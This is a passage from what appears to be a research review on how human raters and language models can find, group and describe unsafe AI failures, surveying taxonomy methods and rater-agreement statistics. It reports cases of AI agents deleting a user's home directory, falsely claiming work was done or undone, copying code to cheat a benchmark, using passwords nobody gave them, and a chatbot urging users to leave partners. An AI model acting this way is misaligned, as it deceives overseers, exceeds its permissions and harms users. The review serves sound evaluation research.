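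Some of the missing topics did appear on Reddit, but too rarely to get a category. The method reduced the posts to 43,000 themes and kept the 20,000 most common before building the taxonomy. This suits tracking widespread complaints but makes rare failures harder to find. About 45% of posts fell under user frustration, a category made up largely of routine product complaints.

The posts do contain failures like those in the invented set. One user found that an agent had deleted their whole home directory, and another said an agent had repeatedly claimed that a system was set up when it was not. Both users posted because they eventually discovered the failure. More than 70% of the posts described harm to their author, and Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Harms to other people, or harms that take years to appear, are probably less common in the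 posts than in real life.

Another problem with posts is that raters would see someone's account of a failure and not the output itself. The account leaves out whatever its author missed or thought unimportant. It may be better to search actual conversations for outputs that match the complaint, much as AdaVision uses a description to find pictures.

### Harms that users enjoy or never notice

A lonely user whose chatbot urges them to drop their friends (G) may be grateful for the advice, and so have no reason to report it, become upset or post a complaint. There is good evidence that such harms exist and that users often like the responses that cause them.

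Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user left moral judgements or important personal decisions to Claude. In some, Claude called a user's partner toxic and told the user to leave, which is close to failure G. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm had a higher approval rate than average. Most of the users who seemed to have acted on a distorted belief still held it and expressed no regret.

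A filter that selects for unhappy users could therefore make these failures rarer than they are in a random sample. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in only 0.076% of conversations, so a random triple would contain exactly two cases about once in 580,000 draws. Raters would have to read about 1.7 million conversations to expect one such triple, which is more than Sharma and colleagues analysed.

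An investigator could select conversations by topic instead of relying on complaints. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software. At 8%, about one random triple in 57 would contain exactly two cases. Triples with two cases of the same kind would be rarer, because the 8% covers several kinds of failure. Even so, an investigator could give raters a few hundred conversations and expect them to find something to compare.

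Sharma and colleagues found these harms by writing definitions and having a language model apply them, so they chose their main categories in advance. One definition covered users who treat the AI as an authority, but the model also applied it to conversations in which users made the AI call them "Master", which Sharma and colleagues count as a classification error. Such errors are useful for discovery, and an investigator might deliberately write broad definitions to include failures near the intended ones.

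Tests that researchers write are less likely to reveal such harms. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) points out that existing audits can miss harms that come from how people interact with a personalised system. A single invented question cannot reproduce months of conversation in which a chatbot becomes someone's main adviser.

Failure H needs a different kind of search. A user may also be satisfied when an agent leaves an error out of its summary, but the record of the agent's actions can still show the error. An investigator could compare agents' records with their summaries, without waiting for anyone to react. It would also help to note how each output entered the collection. If every case of a category came from complaints, the investigator would know to look elsewhere for cases that nobody complained about.

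### Has anyone asked raters to compare unsafe outputs?

A limited search of papers from June 2025 onwards found no study in which human raters answered adaptively chosen comparison queries about unsafe AI outputs. Such a study may exist in older or less visible work, and several studies use parts of the method.

People already compare potentially unsafe replies to score them. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), three to five reviewers saw each pair of replies from OpenAI's models and rated each reply's safety from 0 to 3. They used their own judgement and did not see OpenAI's content policy. Their ratings show which reply is safer, but two replies can both score 0 for different reasons. Adding a third reply and asking what two of the three did wrong would turn the task into a two-out-of-three query.

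Other studies use comparisons to help people notice harms in AI-generated images. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which users compare images from different prompts, discuss what they see and report possible harms. In an early trial, one person tried the prompt "An African man and his car", suspected a bias in how the model pictured people's possessions, and added "in the U.S." and later "in Africa" to check. Forty-five people later used the full system for three weeks. The users chose which images to compare, so the comparisons followed their own suspicions.

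In *Seeing Twice*, Kunzler Maldaner, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 15 people pictures from one image model and then from four models side by side. One participant asked for pictures of an intern working in Pittsburgh. In the first model's pictures, she noticed only that all the workers were outdoors. With all four sets in view, she saw that darker-skinned workers wore construction clothes while lighter-skinned workers wore office clothes. The contrast between models may have helped her, but she also saw 32 pictures instead of eight. The study had no group that saw 32 pictures from a single model, so it can't separate the two explanations.

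For agents, the nearest work is by Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*. Their program compares groups of agent records, such as those of different models on the same coding test, and chooses actions for a person to review. A language model first summarises each action without the details of the particular project, and the program places the summaries on a map. For each point *x* on the map and each group *g*, it then calculates

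Δ_g(x) = f_g(x) − the average of f(x) over the other groups

where f measures how densely a group's actions lie around that point. A high value means that one group does something much more often than the others. The program puts such actions first, but spreads its choices across the map so that the reviewer doesn't keep seeing the same behaviour.

Zhong and colleagues used it to find a loophole in Commit0, a test in which agents have to rewrite missing code. Some agents were copying the original code from the project's history. After the test's maintainers closed the loophole, one model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. In three measured cases, including this one, a reviewer following the program's order would have reached the first confirmed instance of cheating after an average of 1, 4 and 3 actions, compared with about 6, 91 and 29 in random order.

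These numbers measure how soon a reviewer finds one case, not how many categories they find in total. The method can also miss behaviours. A behaviour that occurs in only one or two records may not form a visible cluster, and one that is equally common in every group being compared produces no difference. For example, if all the models in a comparison hid errors in their summaries at the same rate, Hodoscope would not highlight this.

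The program sets the order of the actions without using the reviewers' answers, and reviewers look at actions one at a time instead of comparing them. An investigator could change both. When a reviewer confirms a failure, the program could search for similar actions, as AdaVision does, then show raters three of them and ask what two of the three share.

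## Which of the raters' tasks can language models take over?

Reading outputs takes up most of the raters' time, and a language model can read thousands in an afternoon. Models have already helped to find failures in ChatGPT conversations, as in Sheahan's search, and an investigator could also use them to build the taxonomy. Building it involves describing what went wrong in one output, judging whether two failures are alike, forming groups, naming them and checking the names. A model may do some of these tasks well and others badly. Nearly all the evidence on how well models do them concerns ordinary errors, such as wrong answers and unfinished work, rather than unsafe behaviour.

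### Describing one failure

In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2026) asked language models what was wrong with 297 faulty outputs, without giving them a list of possible errors. The outputs came from 12 datasets and included translations, maths problems and answers to biomedical questions. The researchers also wrote their own explanation of each fault, then used another language model to check whether the two explanations described the same issue. The three best models' explanations matched the researchers' in 65% to 69% of cases.

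That is about as well as people matched each other. When two researchers explained the same 100 outputs, their explanations matched in 57% of cases. Both figures are probably too low, because some mismatches were only differences in wording. For example, when a reply hit a length limit, one person wrote that it was incomplete and another that it had stopped too early, and the judging model counted these as different issues.

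The models in this test, such as GPT-4o, are now several generations old, and newer ones would probably do better. However, the task was easier than discovering failures. The models usually saw a correct answer beside the faulty one, and the researchers skipped outputs that had several issues or that they lacked the expertise to judge. Every faulty output was already known to be a failure. In early trials, models invented problems with correct outputs, and when asked for every issue in an output, GPT-4o tended to list three regardless of how many there were. So someone has to establish that an output is a failure before asking a model to explain it.

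Results also varied with the material. GPT-4o matched the human explanation for 94% of errors in converting pizza orders into structured data, but for only 19% of faulty answers to questions from lifestyle forums. Unsafe chatbot replies are probably more like the forum answers, because both are free-form and people could object to them for many reasons.

Results for robots are similar. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, had models explain why robots failed at kitchen tasks. The best model's explanations matched an expert's for 76% of 100 simulated failures and 57% of 30 real ones, again as judged by a language model.

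### Judging which things are alike

Language models can match the majority's judgements of word meaning as well as an average person does. In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025) used 2,539 triplet queries, each asking which of two words is closer to a reference word. At least 17 people answered each query, and on average they agreed with the majority 82% of the time. Linhardt and colleagues then answered the queries using embeddings from 32 small and medium-sized language models, choosing the word whose embedding was closer to that of the reference word. The best embeddings also agreed with the majority 82% of the time, and one of them came from a very small model. Prompting the models with the question worked equally well only for some of the larger models.

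The embeddings were much worse at showing where people disagree. The difference in how close the two words were to the reference word had a correlation below 0.4 with how much people agreed. The models also made some choices that most people would not. When asked whether "rat" or "meow" is closer in meaning to "cat", most people chose "meow", while every model that had not been trained to follow instructions chose "rat".

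Agreement was lower in a more recent benchmark. Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, showed 115 people two pairs of items at a time, either words, pictures or a mixture, and asked which pair's items were more alike. Embeddings from text models matched people's choices on 57% to 69% of the word comparisons. Embeddings from models that handle both text and images matched them on 52% to 57% of all the comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

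People hardly agreed with each other in this study either. When a comparison had exactly two answers, both people chose the same pair 53% of the time, and kappa was 0.056, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But most of these comparisons probably mixed words and pictures, since mixed comparisons received fewer than two answers each on average, while word comparisons received about nine. On the 75 comparisons with more than ten answers, the variance Li and colleagues reported implies that people sided with the majority at most 72% of the time. The best text model may therefore be close to an average person here too.

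The benchmark's low agreement may be partly due to its random word pairs, since people often had to decide which of two unrelated pairs was less unrelated. Comparing AI failures also requires working out what caused them, which ordinary embeddings do poorly. When Gupta and colleagues assigned robot failures to categories by embedding similarity, the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 32%, compared with 86% when a language model assigned them using the explanations and category descriptions.

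### Building categories with ErrorMap

Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, use a language model for the whole process of building a taxonomy. Their method, ErrorMap, has four steps:

1. The model lists what a correct answer needs, checks the wrong answer against that list and writes a short label for the first major error.
2. It reads a batch of up to 500 labels and proposes at most 25 categories, then revises them as it reads more batches.
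3. It assigns each label to one category.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 within each category, to make up to three levels.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues applied ErrorMap to wrong answers from 83 models on 35 datasets, covering subjects such as maths, medicine, programming and software tool use. From a sample of about 7,000 failures, ErrorMap produced 17 categories, which they call ErrorAtlas. The most common, at 16%, was "missing required element", where an answer leaves out something the user asked for. They found little earlier research on this error, so the method can draw attention to neglected problems.

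The categories are separate partly because the prompts require "mutually exclusive" categories and allow only one per error. A wrong drug dose (D) would go under "factual error", and nothing would connect it to praise for a dangerous plan (E). The prompts also cover which skill the model failed to show, but not who could be hurt. None of the 17 categories covers acting without permission or encouraging a harmful choice, although such failures were probably rare in these datasets.

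One category in ErrorAtlas shows how this can go wrong for safety. "Inappropriate refusal" covers refusals without good reason, but it also has a subcategory for failing to refuse disallowed requests. A count of the whole category would therefore combine two opposite failures, only one of which is unsafe. A person reading the taxonomy would probably notice the mistake.

Most of the validation relied on another language model, which accepted about 91% of the diagnoses. When given each error's assigned category and a random alternative, it chose the assigned one 92% of the time. This comparison is a weak test because a random alternative is often obviously wrong. Few people would confuse a factual error with a unit conversion error, for example.

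The results were less favourable when Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded the prompt for the first step and compared 100 of the new labels with the originals by hand. In 25% of cases the new label named a different error, and in another 30% it was broader or narrower than the original. A second model can therefore accept a diagnosis that would have changed if the prompt had been worded differently.

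The categories were more stable than the labels. When the prompt was reworded and the sample enlarged, 88% of the original categories reappeared, but only 52% did with a smaller model and half the original sample. That 52% included eight of the ten most common categories. Rare categories are therefore the most likely to disappear, which matters because unknown unsafe failures are likely to be rare.

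### Do models form the same groups as people?

Chirkova and colleagues tested whether language models can group explanations of errors as a person would. The model takes the explanations one at a time and decides whether each belongs to an existing group or needs a new one. They measured agreement with a person's groups by the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. The two strongest models scored 0.13 and 0.14 on real errors, but at least 0.70 on artificial data, in which the errors were reworded copies of a few known issues.

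The models could therefore recognise the same issue in different words, but they grouped real errors very differently from people. This doesn't show that their groups were bad, because only one person grouped each dataset and nobody knows how well two people would have agreed. Any mistake in GPT-4o's explanations, which the models grouped, also carried over into the groups.

Combining several attempts may help. Gupta and colleagues had a model build taxonomies of robot failures using several versions of the same prompt, then merge them. As scored by a model, a single attempt covered 90% of an expert's eight categories on average, and the merged taxonomy covered all of them. Covering an expert's categories is easier to measure than finding categories the expert missed. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that no single taxonomy is the right one.

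### Grouping failures by cause with ProbeAgent

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, built a more elaborate system that groups agents' failures by comparing pairs. It works as follows:

1. A language model explains each failure: what the agent did or left out, at what point, under which conditions, and what it should have done.
2. A program turns the explanations into embeddings and calculates the similarity of each pair.
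3. It links pairs above an upper threshold and leaves pairs below a lower threshold unlinked.
4. For pairs between the thresholds, a language model decides whether the two failures have the same cause.
5. The program splits groups that are too loose.
6. A language model writes a description of each group and checks it.

In step 2, the embeddings of the explanations are all rather similar, because every explanation describes an agent failing. For 12 failures that people had sorted into three groups, the average similarity was 0.70 within groups and 0.66 between them. Subtracting the collection's average embedding, which removes what the explanations have in common, widened this gap from 0.05 to 0.16.

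To set the thresholds, a judge model compares a sample of pairs of failures from the whole range of similarity. The upper threshold is the lowest similarity score above which the judge labels at least 90% of pairs the same. The lower threshold is the highest score below which it labels at least 98% different. The judge compares pairs between the thresholds, the ambiguous band, only if one failure is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours. For 1,244 failures, which make about 773,000 pairs, this left 8,655 pairs for the judge.

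Step 5 is necessary because links form chains. If A is linked to C and C to D, all three end up in one group even if A and D have little in common. ProbeAgent therefore keeps a group only if

average similarity within the group − highest similarity between a member and an outsider ≥ 0.02

Suppose A, C and H form a group because A is linked to both H (similarity 0.65) and C (0.58), although C and H have a similarity of only 0.30. Their average similarity is 0.51. If the closest outsider is D, with a similarity of 0.50 to C, the margin is 0.01 and the group fails. The program then removes the weakest link, between A and C, which leaves C outside the group. The remaining pair, A and H, has a similarity of 0.65, and its closest outsider is now C at 0.58, so the margin is 0.07 and the pair passes.

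In a test on 961 failures with a margin of 0.05, removing this rule reduced the number of groups from 505 to 23, one of which contained 650 failures. But the rule is strict, since a single close outsider can split a group, and a larger collection is more likely to contain such an outsider.

In step 6, the description has to fit every failure in the group and none of the 15 closest outsiders. The outsiders serve the same purpose as the third output in a two-out-of-three query. If the model can't write such a description, the group is left without one.

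Huang and colleagues collected the 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of a language model and the software that runs it as an agent. They obtained 565 groups and described 536 of them. One description is of agents that keep planning a necessary action but never carry it out, and another is of agents that hand a customer over to a human and then omit the remaining steps. However, 361 groups contain only one failure, so most of the descriptions are based on a single case and can't yet count as recurring categories.

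### Checking the names

Language models often write vague names for a group of texts when they have nothing to contrast it with. Gupta and colleagues used a standard program that groups texts and lists their typical words, then had a language model name the groups. The names included "robot planning failures", "robot task failures" and "flawed robot plans", which overlap too much to be useful.

Embeddings alone can't supply new names. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, use them to label the parts of image models, but each label comes from a list written in advance. A part that isn't close enough to any label stays unlabelled. An investigator could use the same method to find failures that fit no known category, then ask raters to describe them.

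For ProbeAgent, Huang and colleagues had people check some of the descriptions. They chose 30 failures that a model had assigned to groups but that had not been used to form those groups. Two annotators saw each failure with its assigned description and, separately, with the description of a similar group, without knowing which was which. The annotators accepted 90.0% of the assigned descriptions and correctly rejected 83.3% of the alternatives.

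The similar alternatives make this test much harder than ErrorMap's, which used random ones. But with only 30 failures, an acceptance rate of 90% is compatible with a true rate from about 74% to 97%. The test also left out failures that the model couldn't assign to any description. It shows that people can usually apply the descriptions to new failures, but it can't show whether people would have chosen the same groups or noticed something that the model never mentioned.

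### Testing whether a failure recurs

ProbeAgent can also test an explanation of an agent's mistake by giving the agent new tasks, which raters can't do by comparing old outputs. Suppose an agent analyses some data but never saves the report. A language model builds "sibling" tasks that also require saving a result but differ in subject, data or file format, and the same agent attempts them. If the explanation is right, the agent should repeat the mistake.

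Before using a new task, the system checks that a reference solution passes and that doing nothing fails. Another session of the model then reviews the task for shortcuts and missing instructions. This review rejected 638 candidate tasks that had passed the first check.

Huang and colleagues use a language model to decide whether an agent makes the same error in sibling tasks. They count the error as the agent's general behaviour if they tested at least three sibling tasks and the error recurred in at least two-thirds of them. Of 239 explanations, 119 reached this stage.

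| Result | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Recurred in at least two-thirds of the sibling tasks | 20 |
| Recurred in some, but fewer than two-thirds | 26 |
| Never recurred | 48 |
| Fewer than three sibling tasks tested | 25 |

For about half of the 94 explanations with enough tests, the error described never recurred. Some of these explanations may have been wrong, some errors may have depended on details of the original task, and others may be real but infrequent. With three attempts at each of three tasks, an error that occurs in 10% of attempts has a 39% chance of never appearing.

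The same approach could be useful for studying unsafe behaviour. If an agent once used a password that nobody gave it (F), an investigator could build several harmless test systems with passwords left in view and see whether the agent uses them. The approach is less suited to failures that develop over a long relationship, such as a chatbot gradually isolating a lonely user (G).

### Cost, blind spots and disagreement

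The main reason to use models is scale. ErrorAtlas took about 7,200 requests to a model and about three hours, whereas a person spending one minute on each failure would need nearly 120 hours just to read them. Models are also improving. In Chirkova and colleagues' test, the match with human explanations rose from 31% for the smallest version of one model to 69% for the largest, and Sheahan found that newer OpenAI models came closer to experts' assessments of misbehaviour.

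Scale does not help if the judge misses the same problems as the system it is judging. In ProbeAgent, one model, GPT-5.6-sol, built the tasks, explained the failures, compared them, and wrote and checked the descriptions. It also powered some of the agents under test. If it does not treat using a password that happens to be available as unsafe, no later step is likely to correct that error.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge that using language models to analyse language models' mistakes is somewhat circular. They argue that checking an answer is usually easier than producing one, though they accept that this may not always be true. This argument is reasonable for arithmetic, where the judge has the correct answer, but weaker for flattery or manipulation, where the difficulty is noticing that anything is wrong. None of these studies measured how often the judge shares a blind spot with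 the model it evaluates, so the size of the problem is unknown. Using a judge from a different developer may reduce it, but models that learned from similar text could still share some blind spots.

Models also can't decide whose sense of similarity a taxonomy should follow. ProbeAgent compares failures by their cause and correction, so it would not put the wrong drug dose (D) with the dangerous plan (E). An investigator can tell a model to compare harms instead, but must first think of that criterion, which a varied group of raters may bring up unprompted. Rewording a prompt can also vary a model's judgments, but there is no reason to expect them to differ in the way that judgments from people with different backgrounds do.

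### Leaving the doubtful pairs to people

As a compromise, models could settle the clear pairs while people judge those in ProbeAgent's ambiguous band. Huang and colleagues did not test this combination, since they send the ambiguous pairs to a model. Raters would first judge a sample of pairs, and the investigator would use their answers to set the two thresholds. A program would then link or separate the clear pairs, and several raters would judge each pair in the band.

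The workload seems manageable. When Huang and colleagues considered only each failure's five nearest neighbours, they had 2,614 pairs to judge for 961 failures, with no loss of accuracy by their own measure. At the same rate, 200 failures would give about 540 pairs. At two minutes per pair, one rater would need 18 hours to judge them all. If five raters each judged every pair, they would need 90 hours in total.

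It is less certain that the doubtful pairs are the right ones to give people. In the same test, a version with a single threshold, which sent no doubtful pairs to the judge, did as well as the full method (92.1% against 91.8%). The doubtful pairs may have made little difference to the groups, or the score, which came from the same judge model, may have missed improvements that people would notice. Linhardt and colleagues also found that embeddings are poor at predicting where people disagree, so raters may disagree about some pairs that a program classes as clear.

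The lower threshold is especially risky for rare categories. A set of 1,000 failures contains 499,500 pairs, and in nearly all of them the two failures belong to different categories. If 2% of the pairs below the threshold belong together, the program could wrongly separate almost 10,000 pairs. A category with ten members has only 45 pairs, so the program could separate all of them and lose the category while the threshold still met its 98% target.

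Raters should therefore also see some pairs from outside the band. Good candidates are pairs on which two models disagree, or one model changes its answer when the prompt asks about harm instead of cause. Raters could also compare each failure that is alone in its group with its nearest neighbours, and say whether it has anything in common with any of them that the explanations left out.

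## How reliable are raters' descriptions of failures?

A rater who puts A with H might explain that both agents misreported their own work. This description could become a failure category, but so far it is one person's opinion, and others could disagree with it in four ways.

| What raters may agree on | Question | How they might disagree about A and H |
|---|---|---|
| That an output is a failure | Did the AI do something wrong? | One rater thinks a summary can leave out a small error |
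| That two failures belong together | Are these the same kind of failure? | One separates inventing a result from omitting one |
| The words for what they share | What do they have in common? | One writes "lied about its work", another "skipped a check" |
| How to apply the words to new cases | Does this description fit this output? | One thinks "misreports its own work" also fits C, another doesn't |

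People can agree on one of these and not on another, so an agreement figure means little unless we know which one it measures.

### How kappa works

Raw agreement can look impressive when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs of failures. Each says "same" for 20 pairs, and they agree on 80. If they had answered at random at those rates, both would have said "same" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and "different" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so they would have agreed on 68% by chance. Kappa measures how much of the remaining 32% they achieved:

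kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. In this example, the raters agreed on only 10 of the 30 pairs that at least one of them called "same". That is a concern for anyone building categories from those answers, even though 80% overall agreement sounds acceptable.

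The gap between percentage agreement and kappa can be much larger. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), two reviewers accepted or rejected 500 diagrams of how faults spread through online services. They agreed on 97.4% of the diagrams, but kappa was 0.59. Each reviewer accepted about 97%, so they would have agreed on about 94% by chance. These figures imply that about 23 diagrams were rejected by at least one reviewer, and only about 10 of those by both.

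*TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of people and AI controllers working together, had an even more lopsided split, with 98.1% of verdicts in one category. It therefore treats raw agreement as the main evidence and kappa as a conservative lower bound. That is reasonable for showing that raters accept most of the proposed labels, but for unsafe failures the rare answer is usually the important one. An investigator should therefore also report how often both raters gave the rare answer when at least one did.

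Kappa can also differ greatly between two questions about the same outputs. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators read records of agents working on long tasks. They marked the step with the critical error and said whether it conflicted with the task, earlier steps or itself. On one set of tasks, kappa for the step was 0.91, but agreement on the type of conflict was only "fair", which usually means a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4.

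### Finding a failure and confirming one

People agree more readily about a failure when somebody has already pointed it out. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) studied ordinary errors by teams of AI agents, including errors the team later corrected. A language model marked the errors, and two people then checked 45 records. Of the 73 marked errors that both people reviewed, they both accepted 64 and both rejected none. Between them, they also found 21 errors that the model had missed, but only five of these were found by both.

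The small overlap suggests that many errors went unfound. If each person found the same number and they searched independently, the records contained about 34 errors that the model had missed, about 13 of which neither person found. The true number could be higher, because some errors are hard for anyone to spot.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three experts were each asked to mark, from scratch, every step that contributed to a failure in 289 records. The experts were hired after passing an interview and a trial task. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, and just one marked 56.1%. The paper attributes much of this disagreement to different ideas of how the agents should have worked. For example, one expert might expect agents to search the web first, while another accepts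 an attempt to solve the problem with code.

Some evidence suggests that people agree more on whether behaviour is unsafe than on what kind of unsafe behaviour it is. For *ATBench*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) used language models to generate 1,000 records of agents at work, about half of them unsafe. Human reviewers then checked every record. They changed the "safe" or "unsafe" verdict on only five records, but changed at least one category on 129 of the unsafe ones, about a quarter.

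In a separate check, three annotators labelled 50 unsafe records. Their labels matched the final ones 84.7% of the time for both the kind of harm and the source of the risk, but only 67.3% of the time for what the agent did wrong. Part of the difference may come from the number of options, since there were 14 for the agent's behaviour and ten for harm. Annotators also had to choose one main label even if several applied. Real cases may be harder to label, because the program generated each record to be either safe or unsafe.

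Of the two taxonomies of the eight failures, raters might therefore apply the one by harm more consistently.

### What agreement between trained annotators measures

Papers that build taxonomies by hand often report high agreement between raters. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) built one for harm caused by coding assistants in everyday use. They confirmed 547 safety failures among 16,586 reports that users had posted on GitHub, a site where developers share code and report problems, and sorted them into 33 types of risk.

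In one case, an assistant set up an expensive database without checking how much data it had to hold. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. In another, an assistant changed a configuration file after the developer had told it not to modify existing code, then falsely claimed to have undone the change. Al Hasan and Biswas allowed several labels per report, so this failure could count both as breaking an instruction and as giving a false account.

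The first author drafted the categories from research papers and 118 of the reports. Two more annotators learned the categories by labelling 100 reports together. They then labelled sets of 30 and 39 reports independently, and their agreement with the first author had kappas of 0.93 and 1.00. All three labelled the remaining reports and settled every disagreement by discussion.

These kappas show that the annotators had learned to apply the first author's categories, but not that anyone else would have come up with the same ones. People would also reach a kappa close to 1 if they learned to sort failures by a category nobody would propose, such as whether the output contains an even number of words.

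Joint training can also hide problems with the written definitions. While labelling 100 reports together, annotators may settle questions that the definitions leave open, such as whether calling a half-finished job "done" counts as deception. Someone with only the definitions would have to guess. The samples were also small, so even if two people agree on all 39 reports, they might still disagree on up to about 7% of reports in general.

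Agreement after discussion is even less informative, because the procedure guarantees it. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators identified the agent and the step responsible for each failure. In the first round, their agreement was 0.72 and 0.64 on alpha, a measure similar to kappa. They then discussed the cases until all three agreed on every one. Discussion may well have improved the labels, but the first-round scores are a better guide to how hard the task is.

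*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a similar process for agents that do scientific research. Three experts labelled 50 records and kept revising the taxonomy until they agreed. They agreed more easily on failures that leave concrete evidence, such as code that contradicts the agent's report, than on failures that require judging how well the agent was thinking. Raters would probably agree more easily on the hidden error (H), where the record contradicts the summary, than on the advice to a lonely user (G), where they have to judge a chatbot's influence on a person.

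### Would another team find the same categories?

The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), from 2025, has 14 categories of failure for teams of agents. Its creators revised the list over several rounds, and three annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.88 on 15 records. Other researchers have since used the categories and the records, which gives some idea of how well the taxonomy works for people who did not build it.

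In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) derived four broad categories from MAST and had three new annotators apply them to 536 new failures on web tasks. After practising on examples, the annotators reached a kappa of 0.62 for the main category. A fourth person then reviewed each case and could overrule them. The final set of categories differed from the annotators' combined set in 21% of cases.

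The 0.88 and 0.62 figures aren't directly comparable, because the categories, systems and tasks all differed. Still, 0.62 is probably closer to what an investigator should expect when new people apply a taxonomy to new failures. These annotators had practised together and had only four categories to choose from, so untrained raters with a long list could do worse.

Teams that started again without a list of categories produced different taxonomies. More than half of the records in *MASIF* came from the MAST collection. Three annotators read a sample of 45 records and arrived at eight types of error. Some resemble MAST's categories, but others are new, including failed tool use and invented information. This isn't a clean test of whether people find the same categories, because MASIF classifies single errors while MAST classifies problems in the run as a whole.

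*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compares MAST with a list of 65 types drawn from research papers and GitHub reports. Of the GitHub failures, 63% belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST, while every MAST category matched at least one of the 65 types. Even this comparison involved a lot of judgement. One check on a sample of 50 failures tested whether MAST covered the failure's type, and another tested whether it covered the failure itself. The results agreed for only 36 of the failures, a kappa of about 0.32.

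A proper test would be to give the same outputs to two teams that don't communicate, ask each to build a taxonomy, and see which categories appear in both. If both teams grouped A and H together, that would be much better evidence for the category than a high kappa within either team.

### Correct descriptions and convincing ones

Raters can all agree on an incorrect description of how an AI system fails. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) with a model that detects objects in photographs, so the results concern ordinary errors, not unsafe behaviour.

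Johnson and colleagues used two programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, which look for groups of similar photographs on which a model often fails. For comparison, they made other groups by picking the model's errors at random. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of 20 photographs and wrote a hypothesis about each group, such as that the model fails on broccoli on pizza. The researchers then found other photographs that fitted each hypothesis and ran the model on them. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy on that type of object in general. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

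| How the group was formed | Correct hypotheses | Photographs in the group that fitted the hypothesis, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino was significantly better than random errors. Students' hypotheses fitted PlaneSpot's groups as well as they fitted Domino's, but fewer of the hypotheses about PlaneSpot's groups were correct. How well a hypothesis fitted its group barely predicted whether it was correct. Of the hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from the two programs.

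Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the programs favour errors. For example, a group can consist mostly of photographs in which the model missed a giraffe behind a fence, even if the model detects most giraffes behind fences. The reports about the glasses model had the same weakness, and so would a collection made up only of unsafe failures. Including successful outputs from similar tasks would help, as would checking how often the failure occurs when the description applies.

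The students also described the same groups differently. Three students saw each group, and their hypotheses all had the same meaning for only 25% of the groups from the two programs and all had different meanings for 30%. The groups contained photographs of familiar things such as trains and skis, so raters are unlikely to do better with long agent records.

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can use descriptions of a model's strengths and weaknesses. Twenty participants read 20 multiple-choice questions and decided whether they would rely on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model, to answer each one. They then studied the descriptions and decided again.

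Eighteen of the 20 participants got better at anticipating when the model would be wrong, but the effect varied a lot between topics. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% for questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% for questions about moral scenarios. Stringham and colleagues think participants applied some descriptions to questions that the descriptions didn't clearly fit. An average over many categories can therefore hide a description that makes people's judgements worse.

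Some of the overall improvement may also have come from seeing the questions twice, since no group answered them twice without being taught in between. Stringham and colleagues recruited participants through people they knew, because crowd workers in a pilot had given nonsensical reasons and misread the instructions. Even after rewriting the instructions, the researchers trusted only two of six workers to have understood the task.

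### Do raters know why they grouped two failures?

Psychologists have long doubted that people can reliably say why they made a choice. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which people judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right nearly four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own choices with a plausible theory, much as an outside observer would.

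Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a similar effect, known as choice blindness, in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). Participants looked at photographs of two faces and chose the one they found more attractive. The experimenter sometimes used a conjuring trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they often gave reasons for a choice they had not made, and some mentioned details that only the rejected face had.

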